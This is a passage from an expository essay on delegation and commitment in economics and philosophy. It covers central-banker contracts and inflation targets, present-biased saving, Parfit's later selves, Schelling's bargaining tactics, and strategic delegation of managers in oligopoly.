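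However, the fine works this well only if the banker otherwise shares society's preferences. *Recent Central-Bank Reforms and the Role of Price Stability* points out that the best contract is more complicated if he doesn't. For example, a fine of 1 would remove the inflation bias of a banker with λb = 0.5, but he would still let too much of each shock fall on output, and society's loss would be 5.75.

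The government can get the same result by giving the banker a lower inflation target, as Svensson (1995), in *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts*, showed in a working paper that he published in its final form in 1997. The target should equal society's ideal inflation rate minus the inflation bias. In the example the ideal is zero and the bias is 2, so the target is −2. A banker who wants inflation of −2 minimises ½(π + 2)² in place of ½π², and

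½(π + 2)² = ½π² + 2π + 2.

The 2π is Walsh's fine, and the final 2 is a constant that doesn't affect his decisions. The two bankers therefore behave identically.

π measures inflation relative to society's ideal rate, so the actual target needn't be negative. If society's ideal were 3 percent and the bias 2 points, the government would set a target of 1 percent. The banker would aim at 1 but be tempted up to 3, so in an average year he would miss his target and give society the rate it wanted. *Incentive schemes for central bankers under uncertainty* (Schaling, Hoeberichts and Eijffinger, 1998) compares this arrangement with Britain's at the time, where the government set an inflation target of 2.5 percent and the Bank of England chose interest rates to meet it.

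A third option is to appoint someone who shares society's λ but is content with normal output, like the central bankers in King's model, so his own k is zero. On average he has no temptation to inflate, and he also reaches 5.375.

### Why changing a target is free and changing a weight isn't

If a central banker's inflation target is lowered by one unit, people who know about the change expect one unit less inflation. Actual inflation is also one unit lower in every year, good or bad, so surprise inflation stays the same, and so does output. Schaling and colleagues show that the variances of inflation and output don't depend on the target.

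The weight λb, by contrast, determines both how strongly the banker is tempted to inflate in an average year and how he divides each shock. Society disagrees with its future self only about average inflation, but a conservative banker also divides shocks differently than society would. Svensson therefore concludes that the banker with a lower target is strictly better than Rogoff's.

The right amount of disagreement depends on what the delegator and the delegate disagree about. In this model, the delegate should prefer a lower average inflation rate than society does, by exactly the size of the bias, and agree with society about everything else.

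The government needn't know the bias exactly, because any fine between about 0.7 and 3.3 would give a lower expected loss than the best conservative banker. If it set the fine at 3 instead of 2, for example, average inflation would be −1 and the expected loss 5.875. This assumes that the government collects the fine. McCallum doubted that it would, because a government that wants a burst of inflation has little reason to punish the banker who provides it.

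Rogoff isn't convinced that the trade-off between credibility and flexibility has gone away. He argued in 2021 that the financial crisis had undermined the view that a well-designed rule or target can do without an escape clause, and that Svensson has since accepted that some circumstances call for one. The example with the fine has only one kind of shock, and everyone knows how often it comes and how large it tends to be. But a financial crisis may be unlike anything the contract's writers anticipated.

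### When the contract can't cover everything

Even with familiar shocks, there is a case for combining a contract with a conservative banker. In *Rogoff's "conservative" central banker restored*, Herrendorf and Lockwood (1997) model wage setters who learn something about the coming shock before they agree wages. The inflation bias then varies with what they learn, so a fixed fine or target can't fully offset it.

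Suppose that, before signing, wage setters hear news that will move output by either −2 or +2, with equal probability. As before, a further shock with variance 13.5 arrives later. After bad news, output will be 2 below normal, so the banker will want to raise it by 4 instead of 2. Without a fine, people would expect inflation of 4. After good news, output will already be where he wants it, so they would expect zero inflation.

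With a fine of 2, inflation is 2 after bad news and −2 after good news. Inflation averages zero, but because people expect these swings, they don't affect output and they reduce social welfare by 2 a year. The government could avoid this with a fine of 4 after bad news and none after good news, but to write that contract, it would have to describe the news in advance and then verify it.

If it can't, it can appoint a banker with λb = 0.5 and set the fine at 1. The fine removes the average bias, and the banker's conservatism reduces the part that varies with the news. Inflation is now 1 after bad news and −1 after good news, so the swings cause a loss of 0.5 instead of 2. His poorer response to the later shock adds a loss of 0.375, so society gains 1.125 overall. The best λb is again 0.5, because the condition for it is the same as Rogoff's except that the variance of the news replaces k²,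 and both equal 4.

Svensson reaches a similar conclusion by assuming that low output this year tends to continue into the next. The inflation bias then depends on the state of the economy, and a constant inflation target removes only its average. A target that moves with the economy removes all of the bias but still leaves inflation too variable. To match the ideal rule, the government has to give this target to a central banker who puts more weight on inflation than society does.

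Governments may also be unsure what their delegate wants. Schaling and colleagues assume that the banker multiplies the weight he puts on hitting his inflation target by a number only he can observe. Suppose this number is 1 on average but could be 0.5 or 1.5. In a year with no shock, when people expect zero inflation, a banker with a target of −2 will choose inflation of about 0.67 if his number is 0.5, and −0.4 if it is 1.5. A banker with a target of zero who pays a fine of 2 will choose zero inflation in both cases.

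The banker with the low target resists the temptation to inflate only because he dislikes being 2 above his target, so the result depends on how strong that dislike is. The other banker is already on target at zero inflation, and the fine alone cancels his temptation, so it doesn't matter how much he would dislike missing his target.

Beetsma and Jensen, in *Inflation Targets and Contracts with Uncertain Central Banker Preferences*, also find that a fine does better than a target when the banker's preferences are uncertain. The two papers reach different conclusions about whether to add a target to the fine because they model the uncertainty differently. But both find some use for an additional penalty that grows with the square of inflation, which has the same effect as making the banker more conservative.

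### Caring about something society doesn't

None of these delegates would solve the problem of the oil shock, where the government couldn't credibly promise a mild slump for the following year. By then the shock will have passed, so the banker will choose zero inflation and normal output whatever weight he puts on output. In the year of the shock, society's own way of splitting it between inflation and output is already the best available, so changing the weight doesn't help then either.

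Woodford (1999) argues in *Optimal Monetary Policy Inertia* that if people look ahead, a central banker needs to act on what happened in the past as well as have a suitable target or weight, because people made their earlier decisions expecting him to do so. Woodford complains that many economists consider the problem of discretion solved by the target or weight alone.

In the oil example, a suitable delegate cares about the level of prices instead of inflation. He wants prices to return to where they were before the shock, and he gives this the same weight that society gives to inflation. If prices rise by 4 in the first year, he will want to bring them back down in the second. Doing so lowers output, so he compromises, with inflation and output both at −2. The government could promise this slump but could not commit itself to carrying it out. Because firms foresee the slump, they raise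 their prices less in the first year, and the delegate's best choice that year is to let inflation be 4 and output −4. Society's loss is 20 instead of 25, the same as if the government had been able to commit itself.

Society has no interest in past prices themselves, but a delegate who is fixated on them is useful because he has a reason to keep the promise after the oil shock has passed.

Woodford proposes appointing a central banker who dislikes changing interest rates. In his model such changes do society no harm, but a banker who wants to avoid them will move rates gradually and keep them high for a while after raising them. Spending depends mostly on long-term interest rates, which reflect the short-term rates people expect in the future. If people know that the banker will be slow to reverse a rise, even a small rise in the short-term rate has a large effect on spending. If Woodford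 is right, some of the slowness to react that many observers had criticised in central banks may be useful.

In *Should Central Banks Have an Inequality Objective?*, Chang (2022) applies the same approach to recent calls by some American politicians for the Federal Reserve to reduce inequality. He takes society's view of inequality as given and asks whether the central bank should share it.

His model works like the earlier example of taxes on wages and savings, except that the government taxes savings through inflation, which reduces the value of the money people hold. A central bank with discretion therefore inflates as much as it can, and people save less because they foresee this.

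Suppose that half the population has saved 3 each and the other half 1 each, and that the government needs 0.2 per person. An inflation tax of 10 percent would raise this by taking 0.3 from each richer person and 0.1 from each poorer one, while a wage tax would take 0.2 from everyone. Compared with the wage tax, inflation moves 0.1 from each richer person to each poorer one. A central banker who gives everybody equal weight sees no cost in this transfer, so he has no reason to limit inflation. If he gives the richer half more weight, he counts the transfer as a cost and will raise part of the money by taxing wages.

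Chang proves that with the right weights, this banker produces exactly the result society would have chosen if it could commit itself. The banker favours the rich, but the result is the best available by society's own standard, which in this version is everyone's average welfare.

If society dislikes inequality, it wants somewhat more inflation even when it can commit itself, because inflation takes more from the rich. For the same reason, it is also more tempted to create surprise inflation, so the central banker should be less egalitarian than society, though he may still dislike inequality. Changing the banker's weights is enough to reach the ideal result in Chang's model but never in Rogoff's, because Rogoff's includes unforeseen shocks, and a banker with unusual weights responds to them badly.

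## What kind of delegate helps someone whose own preferences shift?

Rogoff's conservative central banker responds badly to shocks because he disagrees with society about how to handle them. Someone whose own preferences shift can avoid this problem, because the delegate she needs is one who shares all her preferences on the day she appoints him. The woman who planned to wait for her 30 needed the same kind of delegate.

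### Present bias in one number

Laibson, in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, a 1997 paper about saving, uses a simple formula for preferences of this kind. At date t, a person values the enjoyment u that she gets now and later as

Uₜ = uₜ + β(δuₜ₊₁ + δ²uₜ₊₂ + δ³uₜ₊₃ + …).

Here δ measures ordinary patience. It is the constant factor by which she discounts each further period of waiting. β, which lies between 0 and 1, measures her present bias and scales down all future payoffs by the same proportion. If β is 1, she discounts at a constant rate. Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak proposed the formula in 1968 to describe how much one generation cares about those after it, and Laibson later applied it to one person at different times.

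He illustrates it with β = 0.6 and δ = 0.99. The next period then counts about 41 percent less than the current one, but each period after that counts only 1 percent less than the one before. Psychologists had found roughly this pattern in experiments, first with animals and then with people. Discount rates were high over short delays and low over long ones.

Suppose a woman has β = 0.5 and δ = 1, and her roof needs mending. The repair would cost her 6 tomorrow and save her 10 the day after. Today it is worth 0.5 × (−6 + 10) = 2 to her, so she plans to have it done. Tomorrow it will be worth −6 + 0.5 × 10 = −1, so she will refuse. She plans every repair that saves more than it costs, but carries out only those that save more than twice what they cost.

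If she is naive, she expects to feel the same tomorrow as she does today. If she is sophisticated, she knows she will refuse, and she would give up to 2 today for an arrangement that gets the roof mended.

A naive agent can do very badly. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) describes an artificial agent that can take a single reward, which is worth 1/2 on the first step, 2/3 on the second, 3/4 on the third, and so on. The agent cares equally about the current step and the next one, and not at all about anything later. On the first step it prefers to wait for the 2/3, on the second it prefers to wait for the 3/4, and it keeps waiting forever without ever taking the reward.

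A sophisticated agent with the same preferences can do better. If it expects to wait on the third step, then waiting on the second gains it nothing, because the fourth step is too far away for it to care about. So it takes the 2/3 on the second step, and since it foresees this, it waits on the first. But a plan to take the 1/2 immediately is also self-consistent if the agent expects to wait on the second step. Lattimore and Hutter consider the lack of a single answer another reason to avoid inconsistent discounting.

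### Which preferences keep to their plans?

Strotz's result about constant discounting assumes that the weight on a date depends on how far off it is. Lattimore and Hutter drop this assumption and let the weights change with age in any way at all. Write dₖ(t) for the weight that a person at time k puts on time t. They prove that she will stick to her plans in every possible situation if, and only if, for each k there is a number αₖ such that

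dₖ(t) = αₖ · d₁(t) for every t from k onwards.

She may scale all the remaining weights up or down together, as long as the ratios between them stay the same, because multiplying every weight by the same number can't change which plan is best. But if the ratio between the weights on two dates changes, there is always a pair of rewards, one on each date, that she will rank differently later.

The woman with the roof fails this test. Today she gives tomorrow and the day after equal weights of 0.5. Tomorrow the weights will be 1 and 0.5, so the ratio changes from 1:1 to 2:1.

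If the weight she puts on a day depends only on how far away the day is, then when she reaches the second day, she will put the same weight on the third as she now puts on the second. For her preferences to be consistent, that weight must also be α times the weight she now puts on the third day. Each weight is therefore the previous one multiplied by 1/α, so she discounts at a constant rate, which is Strotz's result.

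If the weights can change with age, other patterns of weights also keep a person's plans consistent. For example, someone who cares equally about every year until her eightieth birthday, and about nothing afterwards, will never change her plans. But someone who always cares about only the next ten years may change hers, because she starts caring about a new year each time an old one ends.

Lattimore and Hutter also show that slight inconsistency does little harm. Judged by her initial preferences, a person's loss from changing her plans has an upper limit that depends on the sum of the differences between the weights she uses at different times. So someone with a β of 0.99 usually has little reason to hire a delegate, although small differences can add up over a long series of decisions.

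### A manager without present bias

Suppose the woman hands her money to a manager today and lets him decide about the roof tomorrow. He wants her to have as much enjoyment as possible and counts every day equally. Mending the roof costs 6 and saves 10, so he has it mended.

Now suppose the builder's price turns out to be 12. The manager rightly declines, because the repair is then worth 0.5 × (−12 + 10) = −1 to her today. If she had given the builder a standing order, the builder would have done the repair anyway. The table shows what each arrangement is worth to her today at three possible prices.

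| Cost of the repair | She decides tomorrow | Standing order | The manager decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 12 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The manager does at least as well as the alternatives in every row, and would at any other price too. Today, she multiplies everything from tomorrow onwards by β, so β doesn't affect how she compares plans that begin tomorrow. Her weights on those days are the manager's weights multiplied by β, which is the relation that Lattimore and Hutter's theorem requires. She and the manager therefore agree on these plans at any price, so unlike Rogoff's government, she doesn't have to trade credibility against a good response to shocks.

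A more extreme delegate wouldn't help her. If the manager thought a leaking roof was a disgrace and would pay up to 15 to fix it, his decisions would have the same flaw as the standing order.

If the price is 6, the repair will be worth −1 to her tomorrow, so she would then pay up to 1 to cancel it. Laibson excludes such contracts from his model because tomorrow's self could renegotiate them and because American courts generally won't enforce a penalty that exceeds the other party's loss. A manager who was only going to put her money aside loses nothing if she keeps it.

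Laibson's savers rely instead on assets that they can't sell quickly. At the end of 1994, American households held $28.5 trillion in domestic assets, more than two thirds of it in pensions, houses and other things that are hard to turn into cash, though people also have other reasons for owning them. In his model a sale takes one period, so a saver has to decide a period in advance whether to make the money available. β then applies equally to spending the money next period and to keeping it for later, so her present bias doesn't affect the choice. But she has to decide before she knows what will happen next period, whereas the manager can wait to hear the builder's price.

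### A manager with a bias of his own

If the manager also has a β of 0.5 and applies it to her money, he will refuse the repair just as she would. A manager with a β of 0.7 would value it at −6 + 0.7 × 10 = 1 and have it done, but he would still refuse a repair that cost 8, even though today she wants it done. She would wrongly refuse any repair that cost between 5 and 10, while he would wrongly refuse only those that cost between 7 and 10. He therefore leaves her better off, but a manager with no bias would help her more.

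It also matters whose enjoyment his bias applies to. A man who can't save for himself may still manage her money well, because she is the one who goes without the 6 tomorrow. But if he has to spend his own afternoon finding a builder, he may keep putting it off.

She might not need to find someone with the right preferences if she can pay him to act as though he had them. *Delegation and Commitment in Durable Goods Monopolies* (Coury and Petkov, 2007) shows that this can work for a firm that sells long-lasting goods. The owner's preferences never change, but her problem resembles the teacher's because customers who expect her to cut prices later will buy less now. In the model, she hires a manager to set prices, and each period she decides his pay based on the prices he has charged. If his pay is small compared with profits, prices after the first period follow the path she would have liked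 to commit to, whatever the manager's preferences and however impatient they both are.

Delegation works only if the owner sets this period's pay at the same time as the manager sets this period's price. Her decision can then affect only later prices, so she makes it while she still cares how the next price will affect today's customers. If they move one after the other, prices are the same as if she had set them herself.

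The woman with the roof would have to be just as careful about timing. She would need to commit today to a fee that rewards the manager for having the roof mended, because if she can still change it tomorrow, she will reward him for leaving it alone.

### What only the later self knows

Strotz bound himself by taking his salary in twelve monthly payments rather than nine, although he could have used the interest, and he was surprised that people don't bind themselves more often. He reasoned that people are uncertain about their future opportunities and tastes, and will make sacrifices to keep their options open. A delegate can respond to new opportunities, such as the builder's price, but he may be unable to observe her tastes.

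Suppose most of the burden of the repair is the noise. The total burden on her will be 6 if she feels well tomorrow and 12 if she has a headache, and only she will know which. If the manager asks, she will claim to have a headache either way, because even when she is well she would rather not have the builders in. He still wants exactly what she wants today, but he can't find out what that requires.

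He can either follow a standing order or believe whatever she tells him. If p is the probability that she will be well, the standing order is worth 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 to her today. Believing her is worth 0, because the roof never gets mended. So she should choose the standing order if p is more than one third, even though the builders will sometimes come when she has a headache.

She can do slightly better by letting her later self cancel for a fee. Cancelling will be worth 1 to her if she is well and 7 if she has a headache, so she will pay a fee of 1.5 only if she has a headache. In that case, the fee costs her 0.75 from today's point of view, while she would lose 1 by having the repair. She still does worse than she would with a manager who could see her headache.

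Economists usually study this trade-off with planner-doer models, which treat one person as two. A far-sighted planner makes the rules, and a present-biased doer, who sees the actual circumstances, chooses within them. Here the doer is the delegate, and the planner must decide how much freedom to allow him. Galperti (2015), in *Delegating Resource Allocations in a Multidimensional World*, credits Richard Thaler and Hersh Shefrin with first noticing, in 1981, the close resemblance to delegation within a firm. He also reports a 2006 result by Manuel Amador and colleagues about a person who divides income between spending and saving. Under weak conditions, the planner's best rule is to require a minimum amount of saving and leave the rest to the doer. The minimum restricts the doer only when he wants to spend a lot, but sometimes he will have a good reason to.

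In Galperti's own model, the planner and the doer agree about how to divide any given amount of spending among several goods and disagree only about how much to save. Even so, a limit on total spending is not enough. In a year with unusually many good concerts, the doer will spend too much on them while staying within the limit. A separate cap on concerts makes spending less enjoyable for him, so he saves more. The planner accepts that the doer will sometimes buy the wrong mix of goods as a result.

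These caps are useful only if the bias is weak. The planner then sets a generous overall limit, and the caps curb some of the overspending it allows. If the bias is strong, a strict savings requirement works better without caps, because making the doer's purchases less satisfying no longer does much to make him save. So a person who keeps separate budgets for clothes, restaurants and concerts may have less trouble with self-control than someone with a single savings rule. Galperti cites earlier evidence on household budgeting that fits this prediction.

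### Why should the earlier self get her way?

All these calculations measure the result by what the woman wants today. Tomorrow she will judge it differently, and it isn't obvious that she will be wrong. Galperti and Strulovici (2013), in *The Logical Consistency of Time Inconsistency*, argue that a person who looks ahead in a logically consistent way must care about her overall well-being at each future date, not only her enjoyment at that moment. They conclude that anyone who does this must be time-inconsistent.

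Galperti, citing work by Matthew Jackson and Leeat Yariv, notes that a group can be present-biased even if none of its members is inconsistent. Suppose the roof belongs to a couple who weigh their opinions equally. The husband cares equally about every day, and the wife cares only about the current one. Today the repair is worth 4 to him and nothing to her, or 2 on average. Tomorrow it will be worth 4 to him and −6 to her, or −1 on average. These averages are the same as the values for the woman with a β of 0.5, but neither spouse has changed their mind or made a mistake, so a manager who counts every day equally is taking the husband's side.

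Strotz doubted that anyone could say who should prevail. He wrote that a person is "an infinity of individuals" over time, and that economists have no agreed way to weigh one individual's satisfaction against another's. If somebody sets up an irrevocable trust and later wants to undo it, we can't use the principle that people should get what they want to decide which wish to respect.

He did suggest a practical rule of letting people bind themselves as long as the binding doesn't begin for a couple of years. In 1955, Mr Smith can judge as well as anybody between the interests of Mr Smith in 1960 and Mr Smith in 1970, because neither date is close enough to tempt him.

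This is a good argument for letting the woman decide today about tomorrow's repair, but not for giving her authority over everything. With a β of 0.5, she would borrow 10 today and repay 15 tomorrow, since 10 − 0.5 × 15 = 2.5. A delegate who made sure she repaid would be carrying out her present wishes as faithfully as the one who mends her roof. Strotz mentions the extreme case of a man who sells himself into bondage for an immediate pleasure, and notes that the common law has usually refused to enforce such contracts.

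The repair also has the support of all her selves except tomorrow's. She wanted it yesterday, and the day after tomorrow she will be glad to have it, because the cost will be in the past.

The earlier self's preferences are harder to defend when every later self disagrees with them. Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, imagines a young Russian in the nineteenth century who will inherit large estates in several years. He is a socialist and wants to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He then makes her promise never to consent, even if he asks her to. By middle age he has lost his ideals, and he asks her to consent to revoking the document.

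If a friend has made you promise not to give him cigarettes, you can ignore him when he begs for one. Parfit says this is because addiction clouds people's judgement, as temptation clouded Odysseus's at the mast. But the Russian's judgement isn't clouded, so his wife is free to consent if, as most people believe, someone of sound mind can always release others from promises they made to him.

Parfit describes how the wife might still be bound by her promise. He thinks a person's identity over time consists in psychological connections, such as memories, intentions and character traits, which can be stronger or weaker. If they become weak enough, we can speak of an earlier and a later self. The wife may feel that she made her promise to the young man she married, that he no longer exists, and that his middle-aged successor therefore can't release her from it. Parfit claims only that his view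 of identity makes this more plausible.

This question is practical as well as philosophical, because the arrangement fails if the wife comes to believe that her husband can release her from her promise. Parfit says only that she made the promise, not that she is a socialist herself.

Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, replies that if the later self is separate enough to have no power over the promise, the earlier self had no right to give away the later self's inheritance. Parfit thinks it plausible that people can bind only their present selves. Beck concludes that the young man was entitled to give away only what he would inherit while he was still the same self.

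This objection doesn't affect the woman with the roof, because she is much the same person from one day to the next. The reason to favor her earlier self is that it can compare tomorrow with the day after without being tempted by either. The young Russian can't claim this neutrality, because he and his later self disagree about his ideals.

Beck also points out that the wife will have changed. If about twenty years are enough to turn her husband into a new self, they have probably done the same to her, and then her earlier self's promise no longer binds her. If both have changed only in part, she keeps some of her obligation and he keeps some of his right to release her, and Beck sees no way to tell which is stronger. To hold the Russian to his plan for that long, his delegate would have to change less than he does.

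## How does sending a delegate change what a rival does?

The woman with the roof and the young Russian wanted delegates who would hold them to their plans. The woman selling her car sent her brother because the buyer would offer him more. In cases like hers, the right delegate depends on how the other party will react.

### Why it can help to lose the power to concede

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) writes that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". He considers a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house. Suppose the seller would accept anything over $15,000, and each knows the other's limit. Both would rather trade at any price in between than not trade. If the buyer insists on $16,000, the seller knows that he would pay $19,000 if he had to, and the buyer knows that the seller would come down. Neither has a reason to stop at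 any particular price, so the advantage goes to whoever can no longer give way.

The buyer might bind himself by betting somebody $5,000 that he won't pay more than $16,000 for the house. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000 in all, which is more than the house is worth to him. But Schelling notes that the seller can find the person who took the bet and offer him a small sum to call it off, pointing out that the house will otherwise go for $16,000 and he will win nothing. The seller then haggles with that person instead of the buyer. It helps the buyer if that person is hard to reach or has no reason to give in, and the same is true of a delegate.

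A delegate may be unable to give in because he carries instructions that nobody can change in time. Schelling's example is an agent whose board of directors has authorised him to pay up to $16,000 and can't meet again for several months. A delegate may also have his own reasons to hold out. An insurance company that threatens to go to court over a small accident is more convincing than a private motorist, because the company has to keep up its reputation for the next accident.

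Fixed instructions have the same drawback as the standing order to the builder. If it turns out that the seller won't accept less than $17,000, the directors' agent loses a house worth $20,000.

Narrow authority also protects a delegate from threats. Schelling imagines two countries negotiating their tariffs on cheese and cars. One could demand better terms by threatening to raise some unrelated tariff, but the threat is useless if the other side's negotiators may discuss only cheese and cars. Similarly, a business that hands its unpaid bills to a collection agency no longer has to listen to its debtors' pleas.

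### Somebody who would carry out the threat

Suppose a tenant owes his landlady 800, and suing him would cost her 1,200. She threatens to sue, but he knows she would lose 400 by doing it, so he doesn't pay. Schelling suggests giving the job to an agent who earns his pay by carrying out the threat and doesn't bear the costs. The landlady could promise a lawyer 100 for suing and agree to cover the court costs. The tenant then expects the lawyer to sue if he doesn't pay, so he pays, and the threat costs her nothing. If he refused anyway, she would end up 500 worse off than if she had dropped the matter.

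A delegate may also need no special pay if people already know his character. Schelling mentions the use of thugs and sadists to collect extortion money or guard prisoners, and the conspicuous appointment of a military commander "of known motivation". He illustrates the idea with a small game. One player, Column, chooses left or right. The other, Row, sees this choice and then chooses up or down. An outsider makes no decision but also gains something from each outcome.

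| | Column chooses left | Column chooses right |
|---|---|---|
| Row chooses up | Row 5, Column 3, outsider 2 | Row 0, Column 2, outsider 1 |
| Row chooses down | Row 0, Column 4, outsider 1 | Row 1, Column 5, outsider 0 |

If Column goes right, Row's best choice is down, which gives Column 5 and Row 1. If Column goes left, Row's best choice is up, which gives Column only 3. So Column goes right. Row would like to threaten to choose up whatever Column does, but Column wouldn't believe it, because choosing up after Column goes right would give Row 0 instead of 1.

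If Row hands the decision to the outsider for good, Column goes left. The outsider gains more from up in both columns, so Column can expect only 2 from going right. Row gets 5, which leaves 3 even if Row has to pay the outsider's 2. The outsider only has to prefer up in the one situation where Row would have chosen down. He bears Column no ill will and needn't be tougher than Row in general.

Schelling interpreted several policies of the 1950s this way. South Korean troops were given access to prisoner-of-war camps and could release prisoners on their own authority, which relieved the United States of a decision that others could pressure it over. Supporters of giving nuclear weapons to European governments argued that those governments might in some circumstances be more willing than Washington to retaliate. But Schelling warned that an observer can seldom tell whether someone has used such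 a tactic on purpose, by instinct or by accident.

Schelling worked mostly through examples, as Myerson notes, and economists took another 25 years to build models of competing delegates.

### Two firms and a manager who sells too much

John Vickers explored the idea for firms in 1985, largely without formal results, according to Polo and Tedeschi (*Equilibrium and Renegotiation in Delegation Games*). In 1987, Fershtman and Judd (*Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*) and Sklivas (*The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives*) concluded that owners who want only profit generally shouldn't tell their managers to maximise it if the firm has competitors.

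Suppose two firms make the same product and decide at the same time how much to produce. If they make Q units between them, the price exceeds the cost of a unit by 30 − Q. A firm that makes q₁ units while its rival makes q₂ earns

q₁(30 − q₁ − q₂),

which is largest when q₁ = (30 − q₂)/2. Each firm therefore makes half a unit less for every extra unit it expects from its rival. Their plans fit together only when each makes 10. The price is then 10 above cost, and each firm earns 100.

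One owner wants her rival to believe that she will make 15 units. The rival's best response would then be to make 7.5, and the owner would earn 15 × 7.5 = 112.5. But if the rival made 7.5, the owner's own best output would be (30 − 7.5)/2 = 11.25, so her promise to make 15, like the car seller's promise, isn't credible.

An employer hires a manager who treats every unit as 7.5 cheaper to make than it is. His best output is (37.5 − q₂)/2, where q₂ is the rival's output. This is 15 when the rival makes 7.5, and the rival's best output is 7.5 when the manager makes 15. The employer earns 112.5 and her rival 56.25. The manager sells more than she would if she chose the output herself, and she profits because the rival responds by making less.

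The owner can produce such a manager through his pay. In Fershtman and Judd's model, his pay rises with

α × profit + (1 − α) × sales revenue.

Costs affect this sum only through profit, so he gives them a weight of α. If a unit costs 30, setting α at 0.75 makes him act as though it cost 22.5. The owner adjusts the fixed part of his salary so that he earns about what he could get elsewhere, so the incentive costs her nothing extra. If production is cheap enough, α can be negative. With a unit cost of 5, for example, she would have to penalise him for profit and reward him heavily for sales.

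The other owner can do the same. If her rival's manager treats costs as s lower than they are, an owner's best choice is a manager who treats them as (30 − s)/4 lower, which is 7.5 when the rival's manager treats costs as they are. When both owners choose managers this way, they settle on 6, because (30 − 6)/4 = 6. Each firm then produces 12 units and earns 72.

| Who hires an aggressive manager | Output of each firm | Price above cost | Profits |
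|---|---|---|---|
| Neither owner | 10 and 10 | 10 | 100 and 100 |
| One owner (costs treated as 7.5 lower) | 15 and 7.5 | 7.5 | 112.5 and 56.25 |
| Both owners (costs treated as 6 lower) | 12 and 12 | 6 | 72 and 72 |

Both owners would be better off if neither had an aggressive manager, but neither can gain by giving hers up alone. If one owner went back to a manager who maximised profit, her firm would make 8 units and her rival's would make 14, and she would earn 64 instead of 72. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off. Customers benefit because they get 24 units instead of 20, at a lower price.

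A government can take the owner's role. Fershtman and Judd compare their model with earlier work by James Brander and Barbara Spencer, in which governments change their own exporters' incentives to influence foreign firms. Suppose the two firms come from different countries and sell everything in a third. If one government pays its firm a subsidy of 7.5 a unit, the effect is the same as hiring the aggressive manager. The subsidy only moves money from the country's taxpayers to its firm, so the country as a whole earns 112.5. If both governments pay subsidies, they settle on 6 a unit, and each country earns 72.

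### When do owners bother?

If the owners knew exactly what demand would be, they could escape the dilemma by each ordering her manager to make 10 units whatever happened. Such a manager wouldn't react to the rival, so the other owner would have nothing to gain from appointing an aggressive one, and each owner would earn 100. But if demand varies, owners want managers who will adjust to it. Fershtman and Judd point out that such managers will also adjust to a change in the rival's incentives, which gives each owner a reason to make her own manager more aggressive.

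The best α depends on production costs, which an owner doesn't yet know when she chooses it. Fershtman and Judd find that she keeps her delegate's incentives closer to plain profit when costs are more uncertain, especially if the two firms' costs don't rise and fall together.

The distortion also depends on the number of competitors. A monopolist has no rival to influence, so she wants her manager to maximise profit. With ten firms in the example instead of two, each owner would choose a manager who treats costs as only about 2.7 lower than they are, and the distortion shrinks towards zero as the number of firms grows further. The theory therefore predicts distorted incentives mainly in industries with a few large firms.

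### Competing on price

The effects reverse if the firms set prices. Suppose their products are similar but not identical. The number of units each firm sells is 33, minus its own mark-up over cost, plus half its rival's mark-up. When both owners tell their managers to maximise profit, each firm charges a mark-up of 22, sells 22 units and earns a profit of 484.

Now one owner hires a manager who acts as if every unit costs 3 more than it does. He raises his mark-up to 23.6. The rival gains some of his customers, so it raises its own mark-up to 22.4. The owner's profit rises to about 486 and her rival's to about 502. If the rival hires the same kind of manager, each firm sets a mark-up of 24, sells 21 units and earns 504.

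An owner whose firm sets prices therefore wants a manager who competes less aggressively than she would. In Fershtman and Judd's terms, α is above 1, so extra sales revenue reduces the manager's pay unless it brings in enough profit. Each owner again does better by delegating, but this time both end up with higher profits and their customers pay higher prices. Sklivas also finds that delegation moves firms that choose quantities closer to perfect competition and firms that choose prices closer to collusion.

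When a firm increases its output, its rival produces less, which the owner wants. But when a firm cuts its price, its rival cuts its price too, which she doesn't want. So a manager who is eager for sales helps her when the firms choose output and hurts her when they choose prices. In the price example, if she hired a manager who treated costs as 3 lower than they are, she would earn about 477, less than the 484 she would earn without him.

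Two rivals may even need opposite delegates. Fershtman and Judd describe a market where one firm sets its price and the other, for technical reasons, fixes its quantity. The price-setting firm's owner wants a manager who sells too much, because the other manager will then produce less. The other owner may want a manager who holds back production, because this encourages the price-setting firm to keep its price high.

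An owner can't tell whether her manager should be more or less aggressive than she is until she knows how her rival will respond, while a government choosing a central banker at least knows that he should dislike inflation more than it does.

### Almost any outcome can be stable

The 72 in the first example also depends on what the owners can write into a contract. Fershtman and Judd allow pay to depend only on a firm's own profit and sales. *Observable Contracts* (Fershtman, Judd and Kalai, 1991) allows a wider range of contracts and assumes that everyone knows their terms. It shows that the owners can then reach any Pareto-optimal outcome, one where neither could do better without making the other worse off. With suitable contracts, that outcome is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium.

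In the quantity example, the owners would like to make 7.5 units each, which would match a monopolist's total output and earn each of them 112.5. Suppose each pays her manager to make 7.5 units, plus two more for every unit by which the rival firm exceeds 7.5. Both managers then make 7.5. If one owner switches to a manager who makes 10, the other firm makes 12.5, and the profit of the owner who switched falls to 75. Even a small increase to 8 lowers it to 108. Neither owner wants to change her manager, so the contracts resolve the dilemma.

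Polo and Tedeschi explain why Fershtman and Judd's simpler contracts can't change how a manager responds to a rival's output. A bonus for sales makes him produce more at every level of rival output, but he still cuts back by half a unit for each extra unit the rival makes. A contract that also depends on the rival's results can change this response, so that he might keep his output the same or increase it when the rival produces more. Polo and Tedeschi find that once owners can choose how their managers respond, any outcome can be an equilibrium if it gives each owner at least as much as she could secure without the other's cooperation, including many outcomes that are bad for both.

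Fershtman, Judd and Kalai's result requires visible contracts. According to Polo and Tedeschi, the proof also assumes that the value people put on money doesn't depend on what the firms do, an assumption Polo and Tedeschi drop in their own version. The result also requires that owners don't quietly change the contracts after announcing them. In Merzoni's (2008) *Observable and Renegotiable Contracts as Commitments to Cooperate*, owners choose quantities and can renegotiate contracts until these become public. They can still coordinate on any outcome that pays them at least as much as ordinary delegation, up to the full monopoly profit.

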